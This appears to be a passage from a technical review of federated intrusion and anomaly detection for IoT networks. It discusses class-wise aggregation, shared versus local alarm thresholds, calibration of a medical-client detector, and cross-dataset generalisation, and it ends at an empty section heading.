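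Research outside intrusion detection has already weighted output rows by class. Zhuo and Li (2021), in *FedNS*, tested a version that weights each row by the client's number of samples of that class. *From Isolation to Collaboration* (2023), which uses chest X-rays, averages each row only over the clients that have the class. *Choice Outweighs Effort* (2025) also uses sample counts, and *Intrinsic Training Signals for Federated Learning Aggregation* (2025) uses the variance of each class's features.

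Sample counts might work just as well as F1 here. They would give the LDAP client 98.8% of the weight for the LDAP row and be less sensitive to chance. The MSSQL client has only about three LDAP flows in its validation data. If its model classified them all correctly with no false alarms, its F1 would be 1 and CCA would give it more than half of the weight for that row, whereas sample counts would give it 1.2%. Zhuo and Li found little benefit from count-based weights, with accuracy rising by 0.5 points on one image dataset and falling by 0.3 on another. However, every client in their experiment had examples of every class. Datta and Imtiaz did not include count-based weights in their comparison.

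### What each component contributes

CCA can only pass on what a client has learned, so Datta and Imtiaz combine it with two changes to local training. Clients on which the global model has a high loss make up to ten passes through their data, and those with a low loss make as few as one. The training loss also gives rare classes more weight, so that an LDAP flow counts ten times as much as a normal one. These weights depend on the federation's total class counts, which the researchers took from the pooled data before training. In a real deployment, clients would have to share their counts, perhaps through secure aggregation.

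The researchers added the components one at a time. The scores are means over three runs with the larger network, which has 1.29 million parameters:

| Configuration | LDAP F1 | MSSQL F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.0% | 10.0% | 53.2% |
| + adaptive scheduling | 0.0% | 44.3% | 65.3% |
| + class-weighted loss | 0.0% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| + CCA | 84.8% | 86.4% | 91.5% |
| Full method | 86.7% | 83.8% | 91.6% |
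| Centralised baseline | 86.7% | 94.1% | 95.7% |

CCA changes the server's averaging for only 325 parameters, yet it raises LDAP F1 from 0% to 84.8%. This is strong evidence that the hidden layers already contained most of the information needed to recognise LDAP. The full method adds FedProx, a decaying learning rate, smoothing and selection of the best round, but these additions hardly change macro F1.

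MSSQL recovers much of its score before CCA is added, even though it is about as concentrated as LDAP. MSSQL's client has a larger FedAvg weight than LDAP's and over four times as many samples of its attack. Concentration at one client therefore doesn't always prevent detection, which also depends on how much that client contributes to the global model and how well it can learn the class.

The 0% for LDAP without CCA is also less certain than it looks. An earlier run with scheduling and class weighting, but without CCA or a fixed random seed, reached an LDAP F1 of 85.65%. Datta and Imtiaz reasonably present this as a warning against relying on single runs. But unless something else differed in that run, the model can sometimes learn LDAP without CCA. A method that succeeds in a quarter of runs would still fail three times in a row 42% of the time.

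The configuration labeled "FLAD only" uses FLAD's scheduling but appears to keep FedAvg's sample-count weights. FLAD itself weights all clients equally, which would raise the LDAP client's weight from 10.8% to 20% and reduce the other clients' combined weight from about eight times the LDAP client's to four times. The ablation therefore does not show that FLAD would fail on LDAP.

### FedNova, FedDWC and random seeds

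Datta and Imtiaz compared the full method with four others. The table shows F1 with the standard deviation over three seeds:

| Method | LDAP | MSSQL | Syn | UDP | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 10.0 ± 13.8 | 76.7 ± 32.4 | 79.7 ± 1.0 | 53.2 ± 8.3 |
| FedProx | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 20.1 ± 4.7 | 95.0 ± 1.1 | 79.4 ± 0.7 | 58.9 ± 1.2 |
| FedNova | 28.8 ± 40.8 | 14.2 ± 9.1 | 97.6 ± 2.0 | 79.1 ± 0.7 | 63.9 ± 6.5 |
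| FedDWC | 66.4 ± 23.5 | 29.4 ± 21.9 | 39.8 ± 42.6 | 55.1 ± 39.1 | 58.1 ± 9.8 |
| CCA, full method | 86.7 ± 0.8 | 83.8 ± 1.0 | 94.6 ± 1.1 | 93.1 ± 0.5 | 91.6 ± 0.6 |

The other methods ran without adaptive scheduling or class weighting. FedAvg with those two additions reaches 71.5%, higher than any of them. The 20-point rise from 71.5% to 91.5% in the ablation is therefore a fairer estimate of CCA's effect than its 28-point lead over FedNova.

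FedNova divides each client's update by its number of local steps, so that clients do not gain influence just by training longer. In this experiment, a client's number of steps is proportional to its number of samples, so the division cancels FedAvg's sample-count weights and gives all five clients roughly equal influence. FedNova's LDAP result, 28.8 ± 40.8, is what one run at about 86.5% and two at 0% would give. With equal weights, the model apparently learned LDAP as well as the centralised model in one run and did not learn it at all in the other two.

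*Dynamic weight clustered federated learning for IoT DDoS attack detection* (Beshah, Abebe and Melaku, 2025) introduced FedDWC. According to *Privacy Preserved Online DDoS Attack Detection Frameworks for IoT Systems* (Beshah, 2025), clients start with equal weights. After each round, the server raises a client's weight by a fixed proportion if the client's accuracy is higher than the previous round's overall accuracy, and lowers the weight if the accuracy is below that level. The server then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The original method also groups similar clients and trains a separate model for each group, so a comparison based on one global model may be unfair to it.

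Datta and Imtiaz argue that FedDWC favours large clients and penalises the LDAP client. Their results do not fit this well, because FedDWC has the best LDAP score of the four competitors. They also write that it recovers LDAP only on some seeds, but with a mean of 66.4% and a standard deviation of 23.5 over three runs, even the worst run must have scored at least 33%. FedDWC's larger problem is instability on Syn and UDP.

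CCA's small spread is encouraging, but it reflects only three runs, which used different training seeds and the same division of data among clients. Results could vary much more with a different set of clients.

### A smaller network and a second dataset

Datta and Imtiaz repeated the experiment with a network of only 7,237 parameters, a more realistic size for many IoT devices. Adding CCA to scheduling and class weighting raised LDAP F1 from 0% to 54.2%, with a macro F1 of 70.1%. Adding FedProx as well raised LDAP F1 to 85.2% and macro F1 to 89.5%. FedProx alone had a macro F1 of 71.0%, about the same as CCA with scheduling and class weighting.

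The failure in the small network therefore involves more than the output layer. FedProx probably helped by keeping the clients' hidden layers compatible. The researchers suggest that a larger network tolerates averaging better, but they have not tested this directly.

They also built a five-client federation from CICIDS2017. They first chose botnet traffic as the concentrated attack, but even the centralised model had an F1 of only 9% on it, so no averaging method was likely to do well. They replaced it with a merged class of denial-of-service attacks, on which centralised training reached 93%. With the larger network, FedAvg scored 37.9%, 0% and 30.6% on this class in the three runs, while CCA averaged 92.3%.

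With the small network, CCA raised the same score only from 4.6% to 12.8%. It also never recognised FTP-Patator, a password-guessing attack, although the same network scored 57.5% on it with centralised training. CCA gives more weight to the client that recorded an attack, but this is not enough if averaging removes the features the small model needs to recognise it.

A further test divided the data among seven clients, with two classes each split between two clients. CCA reached a macro F1 of 85.4% with the larger network, slightly above the centralised baseline of 83.8%. But that baseline was 90.9% in the five-client experiment. Datta and Imtiaz retrained it for the new test and warn that the two baselines are not directly comparable. Still, a seven-point difference between baselines on the same dataset makes it hard to conclude that CCA closed the gap with centralised training. F1 on port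 scans, one of the split classes, rose from 0% to only 45.2%.

### Trusting the clients' scores

CCA relies on clients to report their F1 honestly. An attacker who controlled one client could report an LDAP F1 of 1 and get a 54% share of the LDAP row, compared with 46% for an honest specialist with an F1 of 0.86. The attacker could then send a row that ignores LDAP attacks. Datta and Imtiaz acknowledge that CCA has no defence against this. For image classification, *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) proposes having the server probe each client's model class by class instead, without using validation data or the clients' own figures.

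Anyone who sees the reported F1 scores can also tell which organisation has recorded LDAP attacks, because its score settles at around 0.86 within ten rounds while almost every other client reports nearly 0. Adding enough noise to hide this would also distort the weights. Secure aggregation might work better, because the server needs only the sum of the scores and the sum of the rows, each multiplied by its score. However, it would also hide false reports.

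### How few classes per client is too few

Most real clients will fall somewhere between having every attack type and having only one. Islam, Abdullah and Saha (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Hierarchical Fog Federated Learning (PP-HFFL) for IoT Intrusion Detection*, varied the number of classes per client. Their clients are fog nodes, local computers that train on behalf of nearby IoT devices. Half of them took part in each round. The table shows accuracy and F1, which appears to be macro F1, for the 12 classes of RT-IoT2022:

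| Clients | 12 classes each | 6 classes each | 3 classes each | 2 classes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.2% / 95.3% | 95.9% / 86.8% | 27.6% / 27.7% | 13.1% / 26.2% |
| 50 | 98.4% / 75.5% | 96.6% / 82.8% | 22.8% / 55.3% | 9.5% / 27.2% |
| 100 | 98.4% / 75.2% | 98.5% / 83.5% | 69.1% / 54.8% | 31.9% / 38.8% |
| 200 | 98.9% / 79.3% | 98.4% / 77.2% | 94.7% / 62.4% | 41.4% / 49.4% |
| 400 | 95.7% / 68.7% | 98.3% / 75.7% | 93.6% / 56.7% | 82.7% / 48.0% |

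Clients with half of the classes perform almost as well as clients with all of them, and sometimes better. Performance collapses somewhere between six and three classes per client, at least when there are 100 clients or fewer. The server's pseudo-code weights participating clients equally, so with six classes each, clients that have a given class and clients that lack it have about equal influence on average. With three classes each, clients that lack it outweigh the others three to one, and with two classes each, five to one.

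A detector can miss even a very common attack in this way. The SYN flood makes up 77% of RT-IoT2022, but with 50 clients holding three classes each, accuracy was only 22.8%. If the test data has the same class proportions, the model misclassified at least 70% of the flood. Its accuracy is close to the other traffic's 23.1% share of the dataset, so it may have recognised nearly everything except the flood.

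Shorter local training is a likelier reason for the recovery in larger federations than better coverage of the classes, which is the explanation Islam and colleagues give. The average share of clients with a given class is the same in a federation of 400 as in one of 50. With ten clients, each has about 12,300 samples on average and takes nearly 1,000 steps per round. With 400, each has about 300 samples and takes about 25 steps, so its output rows have less time to drift before the next average.

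On CICIoT2023, with its attacks grouped into seven classes, accuracy hid most of the decline in performance when ten clients went from seven classes each to three. Accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 98.3%, while F1 fell from 65.4% to 30.6%. With two classes each, accuracy was 59.5%, which contradicts the study's statement that accuracy exceeded 95% in all cases on this dataset. These results appear to come from single training runs, since the reported standard deviations measure variation between rounds, not between seeds. The number of classes at which performance collapses could therefore change if the experiment were repeated.

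## Patient monitors judged by a shared alarm threshold

A global model can separate anomalies from normal activity fairly well and still miss most of them, because their scores fall below the shared alarm threshold. Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, with ten clients, two of which hold patient-monitoring data. Their federated model caught 92% of the anomalies at the other eight clients but only 29% at the two medical ones. A correction called Platt scaling raised medical recall to 99%, but the corrected model comes close to raising an alarm on everything, and a detector that did so would have had the same medical F1.

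### The ten clients

The detector classifies traces, which are statistical summaries of consecutive events on a device. A trace usually covers 500 events, but each medical trace covers only one. Clients 1 to 4 hold data from Edge-IIoTset, an industrial IoT benchmark, and clients 5 to 8 hold four parts of TON_IoT. All ten clients trained a logistic regression with FedAvg, took part in all 20 rounds, and used the same feature scale and an alarm threshold of 0.5.

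| Client | Data | Test traces | Anomalies | Recall, centralised | Recall, federated | F1, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edge-IIoTset | 3,049 | 47.6% | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.957 |
| 2 | Edge-IIoTset | 2,961 | 46.0% | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.947 |
| 3 | Edge-IIoTset | 3,037 | 48.2% | 0.996 | 0.933 | 0.964 |
| 4 | Edge-IIoTset | 3,048 | 47.2% | 0.994 | 0.915 | 0.955 |
| 5 | TON_IoT, devices | 192 | 0% | – | – | – |
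| 6 | TON_IoT, network | 192 | 83.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7 | TON_IoT, Linux | 192 | 8.9% | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.417 |
| 8 | TON_IoT, Windows | 26 | 46.2% | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| 9 | Medical | 4,959 | 95.2% | 0.994 | 0.288 | 0.447 |
| 10 | Medical | 5,042 | 95.1% | 0.995 | 0.292 | 0.452 |

Across all clients, the federated model had a precision of 0.998, a recall of 0.530 and an AUC of 0.995, the same AUC as the centralised model. It raised 14 false alarms and missed 7,246 anomalies, while the centralised model raised 484 and missed 101. The medical clients accounted for 6,753 (93%) of the federated model's misses.

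Client 7's recall is just as low, but federated training is not the cause, because the centralised model also caught only five of the client's 17 anomalies. At client 8, the centralised model caught seven of 12 anomalies and the federated model caught three, but 12 anomalies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The medical clients supply 44% or 69% of the training data, depending on which of the study's tables is right, whereas the WebDDoS client in the DDoS benchmark is small. FedAvg weights clients by their share of the data, so a low weight cannot explain why the model fails on the medical clients.

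### Swings between rounds

The recall of 0.29 describes the model after round 20. A few rounds earlier or later, the result could have been very different:

| Round | F1, all clients | Recall, other IoT clients | Recall, medical | F1, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| 6 | 0.872 | 0.984 | 0.645 | 0.784 |
| 12 | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.975 |
| 14 | 0.730 | 0.943 | 0.348 | 0.516 |
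| 16 | 0.952 | 0.934 | 0.904 | 0.944 |
| 18 | 0.908 | 0.913 | 0.787 | 0.880 |
| 19 | 0.542 | 0.968 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.692 | 0.917 | 0.290 | 0.450 |

Random client selection cannot have caused these swings, since every client trained in every round. The model had not converged, as the distance between its parameters in consecutive rounds ranged from 32 to 84 and showed no lasting decline. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues suggest that FedProx would reduce the swings by limiting client drift, but they did not test it. A smaller learning rate might also help. The study shows that FedAvg can fail badly on the medical clients, but it used only one training run, so 0.29 is not a reliable estimate of FedAvg's typical recall there.

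### How good ranking can go with low recall

Logistic regression computes a score z = w · x + b from the features x, the weights w and the intercept b. It then converts z into a probability:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when z is above 0. If training lowers all of one client's scores by the same amount, the ranking and AUC stay the same, but the detector misses every anomaly whose score drops below 0. Adding that amount back to the client's scores would correct these errors.

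The federated and centralised models' intercepts differ by only 0.813. A downward shift of that size turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.31, so it would matter only for anomalies close to the threshold. The weights must account for most of the change. Medical traces include vital signs that other traces lack, and because each trace covers a single event, the vital signs do not vary within it. A change in the weights on such features can move all medical scores in the same direction.

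Robalino-Díaz and colleagues also measured how much each feature contributed to the scores given to medical anomalies. The median TCP flag value rose from 11th place in the centralised model to fifth in the federated one, while mean systolic blood pressure fell from 12th to 30th. Oxygen saturation stayed first in both.

The overall AUC of 0.995 overstates how well the model ranks medical traces, since AUC was 0.940 on the medical clients alone. The overall AUC compares every anomaly with every normal trace, and only 4% of those pairs consist of two medical traces. Another 58% pair a medical anomaly with a normal trace from a different kind of device. A model could rank most of these correctly by giving medical traces higher scores, without separating sick patients from healthy ones.

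### Measuring calibration

The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of an anomaly and the outcome, which is 1 for an anomaly and 0 for a normal trace. An anomaly with a predicted probability of 0.2 contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A perfect detector scores 0.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) compares probabilities with observed frequencies in groups. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort predictions into equal-width bins and compute:

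ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, conf is the average predicted probability in the bin, and acc is the share of the bin's predictions that were correct. For a binary detector, conf can be the average predicted probability of an anomaly and acc the observed share of anomalies. If a bin contains 40% of the traces and has an average prediction of 0.2, but 90% of its traces are anomalies, it adds 0.4 × |0.2 − 0.9| = 0.28 to the ECE.

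On the medical clients, the Brier score rose from 0.035 with the centralised model to 0.571 with the federated one, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.014 to 0.657. On the other clients, the Brier score rose only from 0.006 to 0.030 and ECE from 0.004 to 0.039.

A low ECE or Brier score does not guarantee a useful detector. A model that gave every medical trace a 0.951 probability of being anomalous, matching the share of anomalies in the medical data, would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.951 × 0.049 = 0.047. The centralised model uses all the features, but its Brier score of 0.035 is only a little better.

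### Platt scaling

Platt scaling leaves the trained model alone and fits two numbers, a and b, on labelled data that the model has not trained on. The corrected probability is:

q = σ(az + b)

If a is positive, q exceeds 0.5 exactly when z exceeds −b/a. Platt scaling with a threshold of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to moving the threshold on the original score. With a = 1 and b = 3, for example, the detector raises an alarm whenever the original probability is above 0.047.

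The shift b is essential here because changing only the scale would leave all decisions unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compares Platt scaling with temperature scaling, which adjusts only the scale. Temperature scaling could have improved the federated model's ECE, but medical recall would have stayed at 0.29.

With Platt scaling, medical recall rose from 0.290 to 0.990, and missed anomalies fell from 6,753 to 98. The Brier score fell to 0.035 and ECE to 0.007. Recall on the other clients rose from 0.917 to 0.995, but the reported scores imply that false alarms there increased from 14 to about 280.

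Robalino-Díaz and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no separate calibration set, so it is unclear which labels they used for the fit. If they used the test labels, the results are too optimistic. They also report an overall recall of 0.999 after scaling, higher than the recall on either the medical clients or the others. A single set of decisions cannot produce this, because overall recall is a weighted average of the two. They probably fitted one correction for all clients together and a separate one for each group. If so, the medical result required labels from the medical clients.

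### The flag-everything baseline

If a share p of traces are anomalies, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p. Its F1 is:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if a classifier's scores carry no information, flagging every sample gives the highest expected F1. That F1 is close to 1 when most samples are positive. If the fraction of positive samples is 0.951, it is 0.975.

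The medical test set has 9,511 anomalies and 490 normal traces. The table compares four ways of classifying them. The shares of normal traces flagged are calculated from the study's other figures:

| Detector | Anomalies caught | Normal traces flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.975 | 0.500 |
| Centralised | 99.5% | About 87% | 0.975 | About 0.56 |
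| Federated | 29.0% | 0% | 0.450 | 0.645 |
| Federated with Platt scaling | 99.0% | About 78% | 0.975 | 0.607 |

Platt scaling lowered balanced accuracy on the medical traces, although macro F1 rose from 0.288 to 0.645. After scaling, the model raises an alarm on about 380 of the 490 normal traces. Its accuracy is 95.2%, while flagging every trace would give 95.1%. Even the centralised baseline correctly classifies few normal medical traces, so it is a poor standard for judging the federated model.

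Medical F1 was also higher in the first five training rounds than in rounds 16 and 18, even though the model separated normal from anomalous medical traces better in those two later rounds. In rounds 1 to 5, medical F1 was 0.975 and recall was 1.000, which means the model flagged at least 96% of normal medical traces. In later rounds, it swung between flagging almost everything and flagging almost nothing, with a better balance in some rounds. In round 16, it caught 90% of medical anomalies and, judging by its F1, flagged about 22% of normal medical traces. In round 18, it caught 79% of anomalies and flagged about 3% of normal traces. Balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.84 in round 16 and 0.88 in round 18, compared with 0.645 for the final model.

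The corrected model raises so many false alarms because anomalies outnumber normal traces by 19 to 1. With calibrated probabilities and a threshold of 0.5, it labels a trace normal only if the trace's score is more than 19 times as common among normal traces as among anomalies. This minimises total errors but misclassifies a large share of the few normal traces. Tuning the threshold for F1 would change little. Lipton and colleagues show that for calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest achievable F1, which would be about 0.49 here.

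*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) recommends choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost instead. For a binary detector with calibrated probabilities, this means raising an alarm when:

q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.9 if the reverse is true. The probabilities must also reflect how common anomalies are where the detector will run. If only 1% of readings at a hospital were anomalous and the corrected model kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would flag 78% of all readings, and almost 99% of its alarms would be false.

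A better threshold must exist for these clients. If no threshold gave a balanced accuracy above B, AUC could be at most 1 − 2(1 − B)². An AUC of 0.940 therefore means that at least one threshold reaches a balanced accuracy of about 0.83. A threshold that caught 85% of anomalies and raised false alarms on 19% of normal traces would reach that level. Neither the original threshold nor Platt scaling comes close to that balanced accuracy.

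### Client sizes, synthetic patients and a possible leak

The study's tables give inconsistent client sizes. One lists 113 traces for client 1 and 20,880 for client 6. Another lists 3,049 test traces for client 1, more than its total in the first table, and only 192 for client 6. The overall total of 71,980 traces also conflicts with the size of the test set. The 22,698 test traces should be 20% of the data, which would make the total about 113,490.

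A later study from the same university, by Ortiz-Garces and colleagues, supports the larger number. It describes a ten-client dataset of 113,477 traces, built from the same sources. The test set has 12,697 IoT traces and 10,001 medical traces, with exactly the same shares of anomalies as in the earlier study, so the two studies almost certainly used the same data.

Ortiz-Garces and colleagues describe the patient-monitoring data as synthetic, with injected alerts, whereas Robalino-Díaz and colleagues describe a locally curated collection of clinical device records. If the data are synthetic, neither study can be used to estimate how often a federated detector would miss anomalies on real monitors. Oxygen saturation and body temperature are among the most important features, so many of the medical anomalies may be abnormal vital signs rather than attacks.

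Another concern is that one input feature may reveal the label. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues list the proportion of anomalous events in a trace among their features. Ortiz-Garces and colleagues found that such a feature matched the label in 99.99% of their records, so they removed it before training. Without it, they obtained AUCs of 0.993 on IoT traces and 0.938 on medical ones, close to the 0.998 and 0.940 that Robalino-Díaz and colleagues reported. This suggests that the feature had little effect on the earlier results or that the earlier researchers did not use it.

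### The opposite failure with a learned threshold

Ortiz-Garces and colleagues also trained a logistic regression with FedAvg, for 25 rounds with two local passes per round. They used the same alarm threshold for all ten clients, choosing the value that gave the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on pooled calibration data instead of fixing it at 0.5. MCC is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions unrelated to the labels.

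MCC was 0.965 on the IoT clients and 0 on the medical ones, where the model flagged all 10,001 traces. The lowest anomaly probability it gave any normal medical trace was 0.655, which was above the shared threshold. On apparently the same data, one federated model missed 71% of medical anomalies and another raised a false alarm on every normal medical trace. High prevalence alone does not determine whether a shared threshold will cause missed anomalies or false alarms.

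A recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.975 would not have revealed the second failure. The calibration metrics also looked good, with an ECE of 0.038 and a Brier score of 0.040. With an AUC of 0.938, a separate threshold for the patient monitors could have classified most normal traces correctly while still catching most anomalies. Ortiz-Garces and colleagues propose such thresholds but did not test them in this experiment.

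### Placing a threshold with 500 labels

In the same study's main experiment, Ortiz-Garces and colleagues estimated how many labels are needed to set a threshold. They used seven detectors, each trained on a different TON_IoT device and voting on the same events, rather than a federated model. Requiring the usual majority of four votes caught only 31% of attacks. When they used labelled events to choose the number of votes, two were enough, and recall rose to 94% while precision stayed at 76%.

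They then repeated the choice with smaller random samples, drawing 1,000 samples of each size. They chose the two-vote rule in 67% of draws with 50 labelled events, in 92% with 200, and in almost all with 500.

This was an easy case because only eight vote counts are possible. A federated model's score is continuous, so small samples could lead to many slightly different thresholds. About 60% of the events were attacks, so a sample of 500 contained about 300 of them. At a client where 1% of events are attacks, 500 random labels would include about five, so catching or missing one would change measured recall by 20 percentage points. The medical clients have the reverse problem, because a random sample of 500 traces there would include only about 25 normal ones. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the estimate would typically be off by about eight percentage points.

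The labeled data also needs to resemble the traffic the detector will monitor. At the devices' natural sizes and attack rates, the two-vote rule's MCC was 0.424 instead of 0.549. Ortiz-Garces and colleagues conclude that a threshold learned where attacks are common is too permissive where they are rare. Labels from another device can also mislead. The refrigerator detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on its own device's calibration data but only 0.69 on the shared events. More refrigerator data would have made the 0.91 estimate more precise but no closer to 0.69.

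One threshold did not suit every device either. Compared with each device's own detector, the two-vote rule improved MCC on four devices and reduced it on three. On the motion-activated light, MCC fell from 0.50 to 0.07. The overall gain in MCC is uncertain because there were only seven devices.

### Thresholds set by each client

A client can set its own threshold without sharing any traffic. *FedCal* (2024) notes that calibrating a model for one client is relatively easy because the client can use its own data, but that finding a correction that works for all clients is much harder.

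Clients without attack labels can train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on normal traffic alone. Reconstruction errors are usually small for normal traffic and larger for unfamiliar traffic. *Energy-Efficient Hierarchical Federated Anomaly Detection for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) sets the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of errors on normal data, so about 1% of normal samples should trigger false alarms. The study recommends separate thresholds when sensors' data differ strongly, but its experiments use a shared one for simplicity.

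Local error levels can differ considerably. In the IoT testbed of *In-network Attack Detection with Federated Deep Learning in IoT Networks*, the strictest threshold was 0.0649 on one router and 0.0308 on another. Each router's thresholds rise in nearly equal steps, which would happen if each threshold were the mean error plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If so, the first router's threshold would be almost 20 standard deviations above the second router's mean error, and the second router could miss large anomalies if it used that threshold.

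Local thresholds are less reliable when clients have little data. If a client sets its threshold at the largest error among 100 normal samples, its real false-alarm rate has a 13% chance of exceeding 2%. *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar* (2026), a federated study of dental X-rays, found that local thresholds were noisy for clients with small, imbalanced datasets, and warns that a single bad threshold can overwhelm clinicians with false alarms or miss real cases.

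In some experiments, a shared threshold has worked better than local ones. Laridi, Palmer and Tam (2024), in *Enhanced Federated Anomaly Detection Through Autoencoders Using Summary Statistics-Based Thresholding*, had each client send summary statistics of its reconstruction errors to a server. The server generated candidate thresholds where the errors of normal and anomalous samples overlapped, each client computed its F1 for every candidate, and the server chose the one with the highest average F1. This threshold beat local ones on credit card fraud and two other datasets, even when the clients' data differed. But the shared method used labelled anomalies, while six of the seven local methods used only normal data, so part of its advantage may come from the labels. The credit card data also have only 492 anomalies, split among six clients and between validation and testing, which makes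 any local threshold based on them uncertain.

A compromise is to share a threshold among a group of clients. *CF-HFC* (Izadi and Ahmadi, 2026) adjusts the threshold for each cluster of IoT devices according to its recent rates of misses and false alarms. This requires a continuing supply of labels, because an operator cannot measure the miss rate without knowing which traffic was malicious. *CF-HFC* clusters devices by computing power, memory and bandwidth, so devices with very different traffic could share a threshold.

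A local threshold can help only if the model ranks attacks above normal traffic at that client. The medical clients meet this condition, with an AUC of 0.94. An F1 of 0.00, such as FedAvg's on WebDDoS, can mean either that the model cannot recognise the attack or that it scores the attack below the threshold. A client can find out which by computing AUC on its own labelled data. If AUC is near 0.5, the model needs more training or different parameters. If AUC is high, the client needs enough labels of both classes to estimate recall and the false-alarm rate when setting a local threshold, and it should check the threshold again when its traffic changes. A client that has recorded only normal traffic can still use a local threshold to control its false alarms.

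## Devices and networks absent from training

The failing clients described so far all took part in training or could have. A device bought later, or a site that only installs the finished detector, has no influence on the global model. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) defines the **participation gap** as the difference between a model's performance on new data from participating clients and its performance on clients that did not participate. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that most theoretical work ignores this gap. In the intrusion detection experiments below, leaving out a device lowers performance by 0.2 to almost 50 percentage points, depending on how much its traffic differs from the rest.

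### Three datasets and three kinds of test

Bilal, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-centric evaluation of federated intrusion detection models in IoT networks*, used three public datasets from different labs. Edge-IIoTset comes from an industrial IoT testbed, CICIoT2023 from the lab with 105 devices, and TII-SSRC-23 from an emulated network with 26 kinds of attack. The researchers combined FedAvg, FedProx and FedNova with two types of neural network, an LSTM and a Transformer, and ran three kinds of test:

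- **Within one dataset.** They divided Edge-IIoTset among six clients by device or application and CICIoT2023 among ten clients by device group. They divided TII-SSRC-23 at random among five clients, so each client had nearly the same mix of traffic.
- **Across datasets.** They trained on one dataset and tested on another. This required common labels (normal, denial of service, scanning and brute force) and 40 common features, such as packet rate and mean packet length. They excluded addresses and ports.
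- **Combined.** Each dataset became one client in a federation of three, and the researchers tested the global model on all three.

| Training and test data | Classes | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | 6 | 96.0–98.0% | 93.0–96.5% |
| CICIoT2023 | 8 | 95.0–97.0% | 92.0–95.2% |
| TII-SSRC-23 | 5 | 92.0–95.0% | 88.5–93.0% |
| All three combined | 4 | 91.5–94.2% | 88.6–91.7% |

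Bilal and colleagues tested 18 models on two unfamiliar datasets each, which should give 36 scores, but for these tests they report only the largest loss, 30 points of macro F1. Without the scores, readers can't tell which networks or attacks the detectors failed on. If a detector scores 95% on its own dataset, a 30-point loss leaves 65%. With four classes, that could mean an F1 of 87% on three of them and 0 on the fourth.

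### What combined training recovers

Combined training brought F1 back to 88–90% on every test set. All three clients had examples of all four classes, so this federation avoided the extreme label skew that made FedAvg miss LDAP attacks in Datta and Imtiaz's experiment. The task was also easier than the single-dataset tests because it left out classes such as web attacks and spoofing.

Bilal and colleagues conclude that varied training data prepares a detector for new environments. But the combined test includes no new environment, since all three networks took part in training. It shows that a network can get a good detector by joining the federation. To find out whether a varied federation also protects a network outside it, researchers would need to train on two of the datasets and test on the third.

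The feature scaling also differed between the tests. In the cross-dataset tests, the researchers scaled the unfamiliar traffic with the training dataset's mean and standard deviation, but in the combined test they scaled each dataset separately. Part of the recovery may therefore come from scaling, which a new site could do with its own traffic without joining the federation.

The 40 common features are also in some doubt. Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, notes that Edge-IIoTset contains packet fields, while datasets such as CICIoT2023 contain flow statistics, and that matching them by name leaves almost no common features. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) mapped five datasets, including these two, to a list of 46 features and found that coverage ranged from 15% to 93%. Bilal and colleagues would probably have had to recompute the features from the raw packets, but they do not describe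 doing so. They also write that CICIoT2023 has tens of millions of normal flows, when it has about 1.1 million. The 30-point loss is plausible but imprecise.

### The same drop without federation

Detectors trained on pooled data also fail on unfamiliar networks. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest trained and tested on TON_IoT reached 99.79% accuracy, but accuracy fell below 40% when it was trained on TON_IoT and tested on another dataset, UNSW-NB15, or vice versa.

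Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset and tested them on two other networks. F1 was 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset, 0.18 to 0.28 on the emulated smart city of Gotham 2025, and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, an industrial control testbed. Attacks make up 10.6% of the Gotham test traffic and 7.3% of the WUSTL test traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would have F1 scores of 0.19 and 0.14, respectively. The reported scores imply that on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 all four models flagged about 98% or more of the normal traffic and a smaller share of the attacks.

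Hakim and colleagues also tested on samples they describe as balanced, where WUSTL-IIoT-2021 looked easier than Gotham. They conclude that the choice of sample can reverse which network looks harder. Their precision, recall and accuracy imply that attacks made up about 10% of the "balanced" Gotham sample and 37% of the WUSTL-IIoT-2021 sample. F1 rises with the share of attacks, so this difference could explain the reversal.

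### Four causes of the drop

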